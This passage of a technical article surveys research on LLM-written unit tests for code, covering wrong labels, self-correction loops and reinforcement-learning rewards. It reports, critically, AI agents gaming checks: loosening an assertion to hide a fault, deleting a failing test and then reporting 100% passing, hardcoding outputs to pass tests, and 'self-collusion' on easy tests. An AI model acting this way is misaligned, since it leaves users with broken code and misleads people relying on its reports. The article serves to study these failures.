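| Fails | Passes | Reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes | Passes | Misses the fault | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails | Fails | Test is itself wrong or broken | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests that enforced the fault were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as tests that revealed it. In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call to the function raised an error, and the generated test required that error. A fault-enforcing test like this one gives a false pass while the fault remains and a false alarm once somebody fixes it.

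The rule for accepting tests explains much of this result. Systems of this kind normally keep a test only if it passes on the code the model has seen, and a test that passes on faulty code cannot reveal the fault. The 2.4–4.8% of tests that did reveal it still failed after six rounds. An ordinary system would have discarded them, but the researchers kept them for the comparison. Among the tests that the usual rule would accept, 21% enforced the fault in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas, and none revealed it.

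Charoosaei and colleagues then followed the fault-enforcing tests through up to 49 later pull requests, putting the same fault into each new version of the code. By the end, 83–91% of the tests still enforced their fault. Almost all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty lines, removing the fault without noticing it. Only seven of the 2,480 tests began to detect their fault, all in pandas. This persistence is understandable, because a test with a wrong expected result keeps enforcing the fault until somebody changes the test or the code around it.

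A test written by the projects' developers later caught the fault in 36% of the SciPy cases, but in only 6% of the Qiskit cases and 8% of the pandas cases. Even then, the test that enforced the fault remained in place, so a developer who fixed the code correctly would have seen that test fail and had to work out which of the two tests to trust.

The faults were injected, and real mistakes may be harder or easier to recognise. Charoosaei and colleagues report that many of the revealed faults were obvious and unrealistic, so the share of fault-revealing tests is probably too high. They also used only Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model. A stronger model might detect more faults, but if it still had to revise every failing test until it passed, it might also become better at hiding them. They did not test a version without the acceptance rule, so we cannot tell how much of the problem came from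 the rule and how much from the model's tendency to treat the code as correct.

Changes that require little extra work may help with both causes. Charoosaei and colleagues recommend taking expected values from a specification or a description of the change where one exists, and reporting a failing test as a possible fault in the code instead of automatically repairing the test. Sion and April found that working from the requirements first can also expose gaps in a specification. They deliberately left five points in one specification open, such as whether an empty identifier was valid. Verifiers that used the builder's model but began without the code produced questions about some of these points in most runs. The builder and a verifier that saw the code from the start never did.

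## What wrong labels do in a self-correction loop

A wrong label that survives filtering does harm only when someone acts on it. In a self-correction loop, the model does so immediately by revising the program that failed the test. The effect of the revision depends on whether the original program was correct.

### One round of the loop

Suppose the loop runs a single test, which checks the fewest coins worth 1, 3 or 4 that add up to 6. A correct program returns 2 (3 + 3), and a greedy one returns 3 (4 + 1 + 1).

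| Program | Label | Feedback to the model | Likely reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (2) | Correct (2) | Passed | Keep the program |
| Greedy (3) | Correct (2) | Returned 3, expected 2 | Repair the method |
| Correct (2) | Wrong (3) | Returned 2, expected 3 | Break the program, or notice the bad label |
| Greedy (3) | Wrong (3) | Passed | Keep the faulty program |
| Greedy (3) | Wrong (5) | Returned 3, expected 5 | Look for a fault with a misleading clue |

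The loop is designed for cases like the greedy program with a correct label, but even then the repair can fail. The model may rewrite the method so that it finds 3 + 3, or it may instead add a line that returns 2 whenever the amount is 6. With that line, the program passes the test but is still wrong for the amount 10.

A wrong label can make a correct program fail its test. This false alarm does harm only if the repair changes correct behaviour. If the model checked the label, it could work out that 3 + 3 makes 6, so the minimum can't be 3. It would then keep the program, and the false alarm would only have wasted some computing time. But the usual prompt includes the failure and an instruction to repair the program, which makes the model more likely to change something.

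If the program and the label share an error, the program wrongly passes and the loop stops. If they are wrong in different ways, the program fails, as it should, and only the expected output in the feedback is misleading.

*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes a case in which a wrong test led the model Gemma 4 to break a correct program it had written. The generated test wrongly required a directory's own name to appear in the program's output. When the program failed, Gemma 4 revised it to invent an entry that satisfied the test, and the system kept the revision because it passed both generated tests. In the same experiments, open-weight models made ten programs worse. Three of these cases came from wrong expectations about what the program should do, five from security tests that rewarded unsafe behaviour, and two from tests that covered too little.

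### How accurate the labels have to be

Suppose a model writes 100 programs, 80 of them correct, and each program has five tests whose labels are right or wrong independently. With 95% label accuracy, a correct program passes all five tests with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%, so about 18 of the 80 correct programs fail at least one test because of a wrong label. With 99% accuracy, about 4 do.

The loop can gain correct programs only by repairing the 20 faulty ones. If it repairs 30% of them, it gains six. At 95% label accuracy, it then ends with more correct programs than it started with only if fewer than six of the 18 false alarms end in a broken program. The next table repeats the calculation for worse and better first drafts, again assuming that the loop repairs 30% of the faulty programs.

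| Correct first drafts | Programs repaired | False alarms at 95% | Harmful share the loop can bear | False alarms at 99% | Harmful share the loop can bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 11 | Any | 2 | Any |
| 80 | 6 | 18 | 33% | 4 | Any |
| 95 | 1.5 | 21 | 7% | 5 | 32% |

When more first drafts are correct, there are fewer programs to repair and more that could be broken, so the labels need to be more accurate. If a fifth of false alarms end in a broken program, the labels have to be about 91% accurate when 80 drafts are correct and about 98.4% accurate when 95 are. A model that gets better at programming may therefore benefit less from the same tests unless its labels also improve.

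### True tests and self-generated tests

In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) ran this loop with four models from 2024. They used two sets of basic Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP, and 450 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Each model wrote a program and ten test cases from the problem description alone, then had up to two rounds to repair the program. Pass/fail feedback showed only whether the program had failed. Detailed feedback also included the input, the label and the program's actual output or error message.

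For comparison, Chen, Tao and colleagues ran the same loop on the basic problems with the benchmarks' own trusted tests. The table shows the percentage of programs that were correct before the loop and after two rounds. The grading uses HumanEval+ and MBPP+, stricter versions of the benchmarks with many more tests.

| Benchmark and model | First draft | True tests, detailed | Own tests, pass/fail | Own tests, detailed |
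|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, GPT-4o | 87.8 | 92.1 | 86.6 | 85.4 |
| HumanEval+, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 94.5 | 86.6 | 79.3 |
| HumanEval+, Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 81.7 | 69.5 | 67.1 |
| HumanEval+, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7 | 84.1 | 79.3 | 75.6 |
| MBPP+, GPT-4o | 76.5 | 83.1 | 77.5 | 76.5 |
| MBPP+, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.0 | 86.0 | 76.2 | 75.4 |
| MBPP+, Llama 3 70B | 71.2 | 78.6 | 68.3 | 63.8 |
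| MBPP+, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.6 | 74.3 | 69.8 | 69.0 |

True tests helped every model on both benchmarks, so the models could make good use of correct feedback. Self-generated tests lowered every model's score below that of its first draft, except for GPT-4o on MBPP+. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 5.5 points on HumanEval+ with true tests and lost 9.7 with its own. True tests also almost never send a correct program back for repair.

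With true tests, detailed feedback beat pass/fail feedback on HumanEval+ for all four models, by 0.6 to 1.9 points. With self-generated tests, it did worse for all four, by 1.2 to 7.3 points. When a test's expected output is wrong, detailed feedback steers the model toward that specific output, and any program that produces it is wrong.

GPT-4o got 89.8% of the labels right on HumanEval, and the weakest result, by Qwen on MBPP, was 77.3%. But a single wrong label is enough to fail a correct program, and only 59% of GPT-4o's sets of ten were free of errors. If the errors had been independent, only about 34% would have been. The errors cluster in certain problems, so the calculation with 100 programs is somewhat pessimistic. Asking for 20 tests instead of ten lowered the share of error-free sets to 48%, and accuracy after one round of detailed feedback fell from 84.1% to 83.5%.

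In one case, a wrong label led GPT-4o to break a correct program. The task was to find the largest index at which a list element is smaller than the one before it. GPT-4o labeled one of its tests 1, but the right answer was 4. A label of 1 would make sense for a list such as 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 if the task had asked for the smallest such index. After the test failed, GPT-4o reinterpreted the condition in the problem and rewrote the program to match.

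### Why harder problems could benefit

GPT-4o's accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose from 46.0% to 49.1% after two rounds of pass/fail feedback from self-generated tests. Nearly all of the gain came on medium-difficulty problems. Sorting the first drafts by whether they were correct and whether they passed shows why accuracy rose.

| Problems (GPT-4o) | Correct, passed | Correct, failed | Faulty, failed | Faulty, passed | Share of failures that were false alarms |
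|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.3% | 33.5% | 9.8% | 2.4% | 77% |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 32.7% | 56.6% | 8.8% | 1.9% | 87% |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 5.1% | 28.0% | 64.6% | 2.3% | 30% |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 0.0% | 6.0% | 91.4% | 2.6% | 6% |

On easy problems, 87% of the failures were false alarms. On hard ones, 94% of the failures came from programs that really were wrong. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but its figures are clear.)

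The tests became less reliable as the problems got harder, failing 63% of correct programs on easy problems, 85% on medium ones and 100% on hard ones. The few programs that passed on hard problems were all faulty. Pass/fail feedback worked because the first drafts were so poor that a "fail" result was nearly always correct. A loop that ran no tests and just told GPT-4o to try again might have done about as well.

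The gain was also mostly confined to GPT-4o. With pass/fail feedback, Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no overall change, while Llama and Qwen lost 2.4 and 1.1 points because their losses on easy problems outweighed tiny gains elsewhere. With detailed feedback, Claude's accuracy on hard problems fell from 16.4% to 8.6%. Chen, Tao and colleagues point out that the relief on hard problems is not a long-term solution, because problems that are hard for one generation of models may be easy for the next, and the false alarms then return.

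### Leaving out the expected output

Most of the trouble comes from comparing the program's output with the label, so one remedy is to use only the test's input. Chen, Tao and colleagues call their version of this in-execution self-debugging. A tool splits the program into short blocks that run from start to finish without a jump, runs the program on the input, and records the variables before and after each block. The model reads this record with the problem description and decides whether each block did what it should, without seeing the label or whether the test passed. If the record is too long, the tool keeps only the beginning and the end.

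For the greedy coin program and the amount 6, the record would show it taking a 4, leaving 2, and then taking two 1s. A model that knows the task might notice that the program never considered 3 + 3. In the list index example, GPT-4o checked the record of its correct program, found that every step matched the description, and left the program unchanged.

The next table averages accuracy over HumanEval+, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench after two rounds.

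| Model | First draft | Own tests, pass/fail | Own tests, detailed | Intermediate states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.1% | 71.1% | 70.0% | 71.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.9% | 72.9% | 68.0% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 58.4% | 55.2% | 52.9% | 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 62.7% | 61.3% | 58.9% | 63.6% |

Feedback based on intermediate states worked better than both kinds of label feedback for all four models. Compared with the first drafts, however, two models improved slightly and two got slightly worse, so the method mainly avoided harm. It also relies on the model to follow the program's execution and recognise a wrong step, which current models do far better than these four did.

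Another remedy is to let the model correct the test when it believes the label is wrong, as programmers often do. But the model may then change any test it can't pass. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) reports an agent that replaced a check for the exact value 5 with one that accepts almost any value other than zero or nothing, which hid the fault. In another case, the agent deleted a test after several failed repairs and reported that 100% of the remaining tests had passed. Letting a model edit labels can thus replace false alarms with false passes, and the study recommends that a person approve such changes.

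### Safeguards in UTDebug

Prasad and colleagues kept the labels but designed a loop, UTDebug, that tolerates some bad ones. Each round works as follows:

1. The model writes several test inputs, three by default.
2. It labels each input by a vote over eight predictions.
3. If no answer wins more than half the votes, UTDebug drops the input. (The paper gives the threshold as four votes, which is exactly half.)
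4. The model revises the program in response to one of the tests.
5. UTDebug keeps the revision only if the program now passes more of the tests. Otherwise it restores the earlier version.

Undoing edits can protect a correct program from a wrong label, but only if other tests with correct labels can detect the damage. Suppose the amounts 6, 10 and 14 have the labels 3, 3 and 4, of which only the first is wrong. A correct coin program passes two of the three tests. If the failed test leads the model to switch to the greedy method, the new program returns 3, 4 and 5 and passes only one test, so UTDebug undoes the change. If the other two amounts were 1 and 5, correctly labeled, the greedy program would pass all three tests and UTDebug would keep it.

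Prasad and colleagues tested UTDebug on faulty programs written by small models, 325 with ordinary faults and 170 with the subtler faults described earlier. The figures are the percentages of programs that were correct after three rounds.

| Feedback | Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary faults | Qwen2.5 7B, subtle faults | Qwen2.5 32B, ordinary faults | Qwen2.5 32B, subtle faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own critique, no tests | 23.1 | 16.5 | 39.1 | 32.9 |
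| Any valid tests | 34.8 | 17.1 | 49.5 | 22.9 |
| Tests meant to break the program | 32.9 | 24.1 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Tests meant to break it, after UTGen training | 37.5 | 29.4 | 54.2 | 45.3 |

With these safeguards, self-generated tests usually beat the model's own critique by a wide margin. Voting on the labels contributed most. On ordinary faults, the trained 7B model's result fell from 37.5% to 26.2% without voting, but only to 34.4% without undoing edits. Removing voting lowered the result by only 4.0 points on ordinary valid tests, which fits the earlier finding that small models label fault-exposing inputs less accurately.

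However, every program in this experiment was faulty at the start, so no correct draft could raise a false alarm. This is the most favourable setting for a repair loop. UTDebug's rule for undoing edits should protect some correct drafts, but these results don't measure how many. The procedure also requires many predictions. Three inputs with eight predictions each over three rounds come to 72 for one program, before any repairs or replacements for dropped inputs.

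A gate that accepts revisions based on their test results is also only as reliable as the tests. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) examines repairs to programs after a change in a library they use. A gate built from Qwen3-8B's own tests would have accepted 24% of the wrong repairs, while one built from the tests of a separate test writer with the same prompt would have accepted 7%. The smaller models wrote fewer valid tests, so their gates were weaker.

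### When the test misses the fault

In one seemingly anomalous UTDebug result, Qwen2.5 32B scored 22.9% on subtle faults with ordinary valid tests, ten points lower than in the loop with no tests. Wrong labels could explain this, but so could tests that miss the fault, because they give a false pass that can end the loop early.

Bansal, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *VIBEPASS*, found a similar effect in twelve much stronger models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They collected 173 faulty contest solutions, each of which passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests. They told the model that the program was faulty and asked for a repair. On average, 58.6% of the repairs were correct when the model worked without a test, compared with 51.8% when it first had to write its own test to expose the fault.

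Wrong labels caused fewer failures than poorly chosen inputs. When Bansal and colleagues asked models for a fault-exposing test, 86.4% of the inputs were valid and 78.1% of the tests had both a valid input and the right label, but only 63.8% of the inputs exposed the fault. The label was right for about 96% of the inputs that did. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with a correct fault-exposing test for 79.8% of the programs, compared with 26.0% for the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

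Self-generated tests that exposed the fault led to repairs at least as good as those guided by external tests, but tests that missed it led to worse repairs than no test at all. Part of this difference may come from the problems themselves, since a model that can find a fault-exposing input probably understands the program better and would have repaired it more often anyway. The average loss is harder to explain this way because it compares the same models on the same programs. A test that misses the fault seems to draw the model's attention to the wrong part of the code, even when its label is correct.

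### Agents that write tests as they work

Outside these benchmarks, a model often works as an agent that can open files, run commands and decide whether to write a test. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,000 runs of such agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported issues from open-source Python projects. Six models attempted every issue with a standard prompt (3,000 runs), and four of them attempted every issue again with a prompt that either encouraged or discouraged new test files.

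With the standard prompt, models that wrote more tests did not consistently solve more issues. GPT-5.2 created test files for 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 created them for 83.6% and solved 74.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. The models may also differ in general ability, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the tests. The experiments with changed prompts come closer to doing so.

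| Model | New prompt | Issues where the agent started or stopped writing tests | Solved before | Solved after | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 points |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 points |

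None of the differences is statistically significant. Input and output volumes changed more clearly. GPT-5.2 produced 19.8% more output when prompted to write tests, and Kimi K2 Thinking used 49.0% less input when told not to write them.

Many of these test files contained few labels, so it is too early to conclude that self-generated labels don't matter. In tests from the five models that wrote enough to analyse, Chen, Peng and colleagues counted 44,196 statements that print a value from the running program and 8,796 assertions, which check a condition automatically. A little over half of the assertions required an exact expected value, which gives about 5,000 labels in the sense used here, or between two and three for each issue with a test file.

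When the program prints a value, the agent sees the output before judging it, much as it does with the record of intermediate states. A wrong label then can't raise an automatic false alarm. But the agent still needs some idea of the right answer. Because it has already seen the output when it forms or applies that idea, it might accept a plausible wrong value that it would have rejected if it had written down a prediction first.

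The study did not measure whether the labels were correct, so its results could mean that the tests had no effect or that their benefits and harms cancelled out. With the new prompt, GPT-5.2 solved 27 issues it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. Some of these changes would happen in any repeated run, and each prompt was run only once per issue. Agents discouraged from writing tests could still use the project's existing human-written tests or run quick checks without saving a file. Some runs also used different software versions. The intervals for Kimi and DeepSeek include the possibility of a real loss of several points when agents stop writing tests.

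### Self-correction without outside feedback

Broader research on self-correction gives some reason to expect these mixed results. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues surveyed work up to 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no convincing evidence that models could correct themselves in general tasks when all the feedback came from prompting the same model. Correction did work with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running code, and in tasks where an answer is much easier to check than to produce. They concluded that models could use good feedback but struggled to generate it.

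Some earlier successes relied on information that a real user would lack. Reflexion, a well-known 2023 method, wrote its own tests but used hidden true tests to decide which programs to repair, as Chen, Tao and colleagues point out. This protects correct programs from false alarms, which are the method's main risk.

A self-generated test provides only partly external feedback. Running the program gives the model new information about what the program returns, but the label that output is compared with is still the model's own opinion.

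Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured how often revision helps and harms when a model has no outside feedback at all. The study covers 29 open-weight models on three sets of questions in reading, arithmetic and causal reasoning. If A is the accuracy of the first answers, R the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and H the share of right answers that it spoils, then accuracy changes by

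(1 − A) × R − A × H.

The effect of revision on accuracy depends heavily on how accurate the model was at the start. Llama 3.1 8B on arithmetic problems and Llama 3.1 70B on reading questions both corrected 35.0% of their wrong answers. The 8B model changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with only 5.4% for the 70B model. Yet the 8B model's accuracy rose by 25.5 points and the 70B model's fell by 1.1, because the 8B model started with 17% of its answers right and the 70B model with 89%. Across the study, revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task.

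Setting the change to zero shows that revision stops paying once first-draft accuracy exceeds R / (R + H). This is 65% for the 8B model and 87% for the 70B model. The same expression appears in Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, as the level that accuracy approaches over many rounds. If R and H stay constant, accuracy after t rounds is

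A_t = U − (1 − R − H)^t × (U − A₀), where U = R / (R + H)

and A₀ is the accuracy of the first answers. The final level does not depend on A₀, so a model that starts above U gets steadily worse. If a perfect checker protects every right answer, H is zero and accuracy climbs towards 100%. The gains from correct labels in FCoReBench came from something close to this case. Yang, Zhang and colleagues estimated the rates from one round of revision without outside feedback, and the resulting curves closely matched five rounds of real results for eight models.

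The formula also gives a ceiling for the example with 100 programs. Suppose again that the loop repairs 30% of faulty programs in a round, and that a fifth of false alarms lead it to break a correct program. With five tests at 95% label accuracy, H is a fifth of 22.6%, or 4.5%, and the share of correct programs approaches 87%. With 99% label accuracy, H is about 1% and the ceiling is 97%. A real loop would differ somewhat, because a program that passes every test leaves the loop, and one that fails because of a wrong label may be tested against the same label in the next round.

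Work from 2025 and 2026 is less uniformly negative. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan et al., 2025) reports large average gains on difficult science questions, even for some methods without outside help. The gains on code are much smaller. On HumanEval, four self-correction methods changed average accuracy by between −5.3 and +4.6 points from a baseline of 72.7%, and models already trained to reason at length generally gained little. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) finds that on tasks with objective answers, revision without new information behaves like answering the question again. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) cites work by Tsui on a "blind spot", where models correct errors from an outside source more readily than their own. Adding the word "Wait" restores some of the missing corrections. Researchers have also trained models directly to correct themselves, so the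 limits found with prompting alone may not be permanent.

The wording of the request to revise also affects accuracy. Zhang gave eleven models the same first answers to reading questions, with five different instructions to revise them. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least, and more forceful demands to switch answers turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. Telling a model that a test has failed and ordering it to fix the program is about as forceful as such an instruction can be. When the label comes from the model itself, it seems wiser to report that the program and the label disagree and ask the model to work out which is wrong before it changes either.

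## Using self-made tests as a training reward

A self-correction loop uses test results to revise one program at a time. In reinforcement learning, test results update the model that writes the programs, so a wrong label can also affect the model's later work on other problems.

### From a test result to a change in the model

A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), works as follows:

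1. The model writes several programs for one problem.
2. A computer runs each program on the tests and assigns it a reward, such as 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the program's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that programs with a positive advantage become more likely and programs with a negative one less likely.

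Suppose a model writes eight coin programs, five correct and three greedy, and the only test is the amount 6. With the right label, 2, each correct program has an advantage of +0.77 and each greedy one has −1.29. With the label 3, the greedy programs get +1.29 and the correct ones −0.77, so the model learns to write greedy programs. With the label 5, all eight programs fail, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

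Training therefore tolerates occasional slips in the labels better than a repair loop, which would try to repair a correct program because of the label 5. But a label that shares an error with some of the programs does more harm in training. In a repair loop it breaks one program, and a safeguard can restore the earlier version, whereas in training it makes the model more likely to use the greedy method in general. If the same model writes the next labels, more of those will come from the greedy method too.

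*Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes unreliable rewards by two rates: how often wrong answers pass and how often correct answers fail. If the two rates add up to less than 100%, correct programs still receive a higher reward on average than wrong ones. This condition is easy to meet. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained code models on randomly flipped test results and concluded that the verifier does not have to be perfect.

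Unlike random flips, though, a wrong label such as 3 favours the same greedy program every time the problem comes up. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) makes this point about existing test suites, citing an audit in which 25–28.5% of the tasks examined in two public benchmarks accepted at least one wrong program. It calls such a gap "a standing reward for a specific wrong program", but also reports that the average effect on held-out problems is bounded.

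### Anchoring the reward in true tests

Training a model to write better tests as well as better programs requires a separate reward for the tests. If the reward goes to any test that correct programs pass, the model drifts towards tests that almost any program passes. A test with the amount 1 and the label 1 gets the same reward as one with the amount 6 and the label 2, and the model is less likely to mislabel the easier test.

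Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, designed a reward against this drift. In their method, CURE, one model writes 16 programs and 16 test cases for each problem, and a computer runs all the programs on these tests and on a set of true tests. The rewards are:

- **Program:** the number of true tests it passes.
- **Test that every correct program passes:** plus the number of faulty programs that fail it.
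- **Test that some correct program fails:** minus the number of faulty programs that pass it.

A program counts as correct here if it passes all the true tests. (The printed formula multiplies over all the programs instead of only the correct ones, which would make the test reward never positive, but the paper's explanation is clear.) With five correct and three greedy coin programs, the rewards compare like this:

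| Amount and label | Reward for being passed by correct programs | CURE's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6, labelled 2 | 1 | +3 |
| 5, labelled 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 6, labelled 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6, labelled 3 | 0 | −3 |

Only the test that tells the programs apart earns anything, and the label that favours the greedy programs costs the most.

The reward comes from a simple probability model. Let p be the share of labels that are right, a the chance that a faulty program passes a test with a right label, and b the chance that it passes one with a wrong label. A correct program passes every right label and fails every wrong one. On each test, its expected lead over a faulty program is

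μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b.

If μ is positive, more tests make the correct program more likely to have the higher total. With m tests, the probability is at least 1 − e^(−μ²m/8), though this bound is loose. If 60% of labels are right, and faulty programs pass half of the tests with right labels and 15% of those with wrong ones, μ is 0.24. With 16 independent tests, the correct program then has the higher total about 94% of the time, while the bound guarantees only 11%.

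The last term captures the effect of shared errors. If a faulty program passes 80% of the wrong labels instead of 15%, μ falls to −0.02, and adding tests makes the faulty program more likely to win.

The researchers trained general-purpose Qwen2.5 models for 350 steps on 4,500 fairly easy contest problems, and the reasoning model Qwen3-4B for 50 steps. The table shows each model's average result over five benchmarks. The last column shows the results when 16 tests written by the model are used to choose among 16 of its programs.

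| Model | Test cases right | Single program right | Chosen program right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.3% → 60.0% | 30.2% → 34.5% | 36.5% → 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 40.2% → 82.9% | 35.8% → 42.1% | 45.2% → 53.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.4% → 78.5% | 63.4% → 64.9% | 69.0% → 70.8% |

The large rise in label accuracy may come partly from choosing easier inputs. CURE prompts the model to start with an input it can handle reliably and to change the input if it is unsure of the output. This should help with labelling, but the tests must still expose faults. In a shorter experiment with the 14B model, CURE's reward made the tests better at this than the simple reward did. Faulty programs still passed 36.5% of the correctly labelled tests under CURE's reward, compared with 42.2% under the simple reward. They also passed fewer of the incorrectly labelled tests, 9.1% compared with 14.7%.

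CURE needs no reference solutions, but it uses true tests with trusted labels. The program reward uses only those tests, so the gain in single programs is not evidence that self-generated labels can teach a model to program. A separate experiment comes closer to showing this. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 14B for 150 steps on tests written by the finished 4B model, and it improved about as much as with true tests. However, the 4B model had learned to write tests with the help of true ones.

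### Rewarding agreement without true labels

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroCoder*, removed the true tests altogether. One model again plays both roles, and each training step uses only what happens when its programs meet its tests:

1. The model writes eight programs and, from the problem description alone, eight sets of tests.
2. A computer runs every program on every test.
3. A selector, such as CodeT, picks a group of programs that seem likely to be correct.
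4. A program earns 1 if it is in the group and 0 otherwise.
5. The system draws one program from the group at random and uses it to reward the tests.

The test reward is

R = agreement + λ × (share of mutants caught) − (1 if the test cannot run).

Agreement is 1 if the drawn program passes the test and 0 otherwise. Mutants are copies of that program with a small deliberate change. For example, a mutant of the correct coin program might replace the coin of 4 with a coin of 5. It still returns 1 for the amount 1, so that test does not catch it, but it returns 2 instead of the correct 1 for the amount 4. The weight λ rises from 1 to 1.5 during training, so the model first learns to write valid tests and then tests that catch more mutants.

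The mutants reduce the reward for trivial tests, but they don't correct a shared error. If the selector picks a greedy program, the label 3 for the amount 6 earns the agreement reward, and the mutants make the tests check more precisely for the greedy program's behaviour.

The formula as printed also has a problem. If a label is absurd, all the mutants fail the test, so it would earn the full mutant reward and could score higher than a correct but easy test. When measuring the tests, the researchers probably counted only those that the unaltered program passes, because the published mutation scores are too low for them to have counted the rest. If the training reward lacked that condition, it would have encouraged wrong labels.

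Fan and colleagues started from 5,000 problems in APPS, a public collection, and dropped those where the programs and tests produced too little variety in passes and failures. This left between 990 and 1,396 problems, depending on the model. They then trained three models for 150 steps. The table gives the percentage of correct programs, averaged over six sets of problems.

| Training | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B |
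|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | 30.4 | 34.7 |
| Programs only, own tests written beforehand | 17.1 | 29.6 | 31.1 |
| Programs only, own tests written during training | 16.6 | 30.3 | 32.9 |
| ZeroCoder, worst to best selector | 18.8–20.2 | 33.5–34.6 | 35.1–39.8 |
| ZeroCoder with ten labelled problems | 21.1 | 35.8 | 42.2 |
| True solutions and tests | 21.6 | 35.4 | 43.2 |

The second and third rows most directly test self-generated labels as a reward, because a program received a reward of 1 only if it passed all the model's own tests. Accuracy fell in all six cases, though in one by only 0.1 points. With ZeroCoder's selector and test training, accuracy rose for every model.

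The size of the gains is less certain. The paper's headline 14.5% improvement for the 7B model is the rise from 34.7 to 39.8 with the best of four selectors, and the worst selector added only 0.4 points. No selector was best for all three models, and someone without true tests could not have known which to choose. Two of the six problem sets also have only 60 problems each, so one problem changes the score on either set by 1.7 points.

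The selector that produced the best programs lowered the 7B model's label accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 84.4% to 75.2%, but raised the share of mutants caught by an average test from 6.2% to 20.1%. CodeT raised label accuracy to 91.3% and the share of mutants caught to 15.2%, but the average score for its programs was 3.5 points lower. In this comparison, tests that caught more mutants accompanied better programs, even though more of their labels were wrong. Removing the mutant reward from the version with ten labelled problems lowered the 7B model's average score from 42.2 to 35.3, close to its starting value.

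Those ten problems come with true tests, so that version is not label-free. Before each step, it tries 80 settings of the selector on them and keeps the one that picks the greatest number of correct programs. The other selectors had the same ten problems but were not adjusted this way, and they reached only 35.0 to 37.4. A little trusted data seems to help more when it is used to check the selector than when it is used as extra training material.

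### Two models with opposed rewards

A test writer that can read the program could target its weak points. But if one model writes both the program and the tests and is rewarded for both, it can also write easy tests for its own program, and the reward for passing them offsets the penalty for weak testing. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-collusion. CURE and ZeroCoder both hide the programs from the test writer, and CURE also excludes self-made tests from the program reward.

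Code-A1 uses two separate models, both trained from the same starting point:

1. The code model writes eight programs for a problem.
2. The test model reads each program and writes sets of five test cases meant to break it.
3. A reference solution checks the tests. The system replaces wrong labels with the right ones and discards inputs that crash or repeat.
4. The system stores tests that the programs fail in a "Mistake Book" and removes them once later programs pass them reliably.

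Let N be the share of new tests that a program passes, O the share of stored tests it passes, and V the share of new test cases that were valid before any correction. The rewards are

- code model: (O + N) / 2
- test model: V / 2 + (O − N + 1) / 4

If there are no stored tests yet, the code model's reward is N and the test model's reward is V / 2 + (1 − N) / 2. Suppose the test model writes tests for the greedy coin program. If it picks the amounts 1 to 5 and labels them all correctly, its reward is 0.5, because the program passes every test. If it picks 6, 10, 14, 18 and 22 and gets one label wrong, its reward is 0.9, because the program fails all five tests once that label is corrected. Against a correct program, the same five tests would earn 0.4, less than the 0.5 for the easy ones.

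The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 9,688 hard problems for 111 steps. The self-play model in the table writes both programs and tests but can't see its programs when it writes the tests. The first four columns of results are averages over three programming benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Existing tests | Self-play | Code-A1 | Test cases right, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
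| 1.5B | 51.2% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 57.0% | 18.3% → 27.4% |
| 3B | 60.8% | 65.1% | 64.7% | 66.2% | 19.8% → 27.8% |
| 7B | 68.4% | 70.4% | 70.4% | 70.7% | 27.7% → 36.8% |

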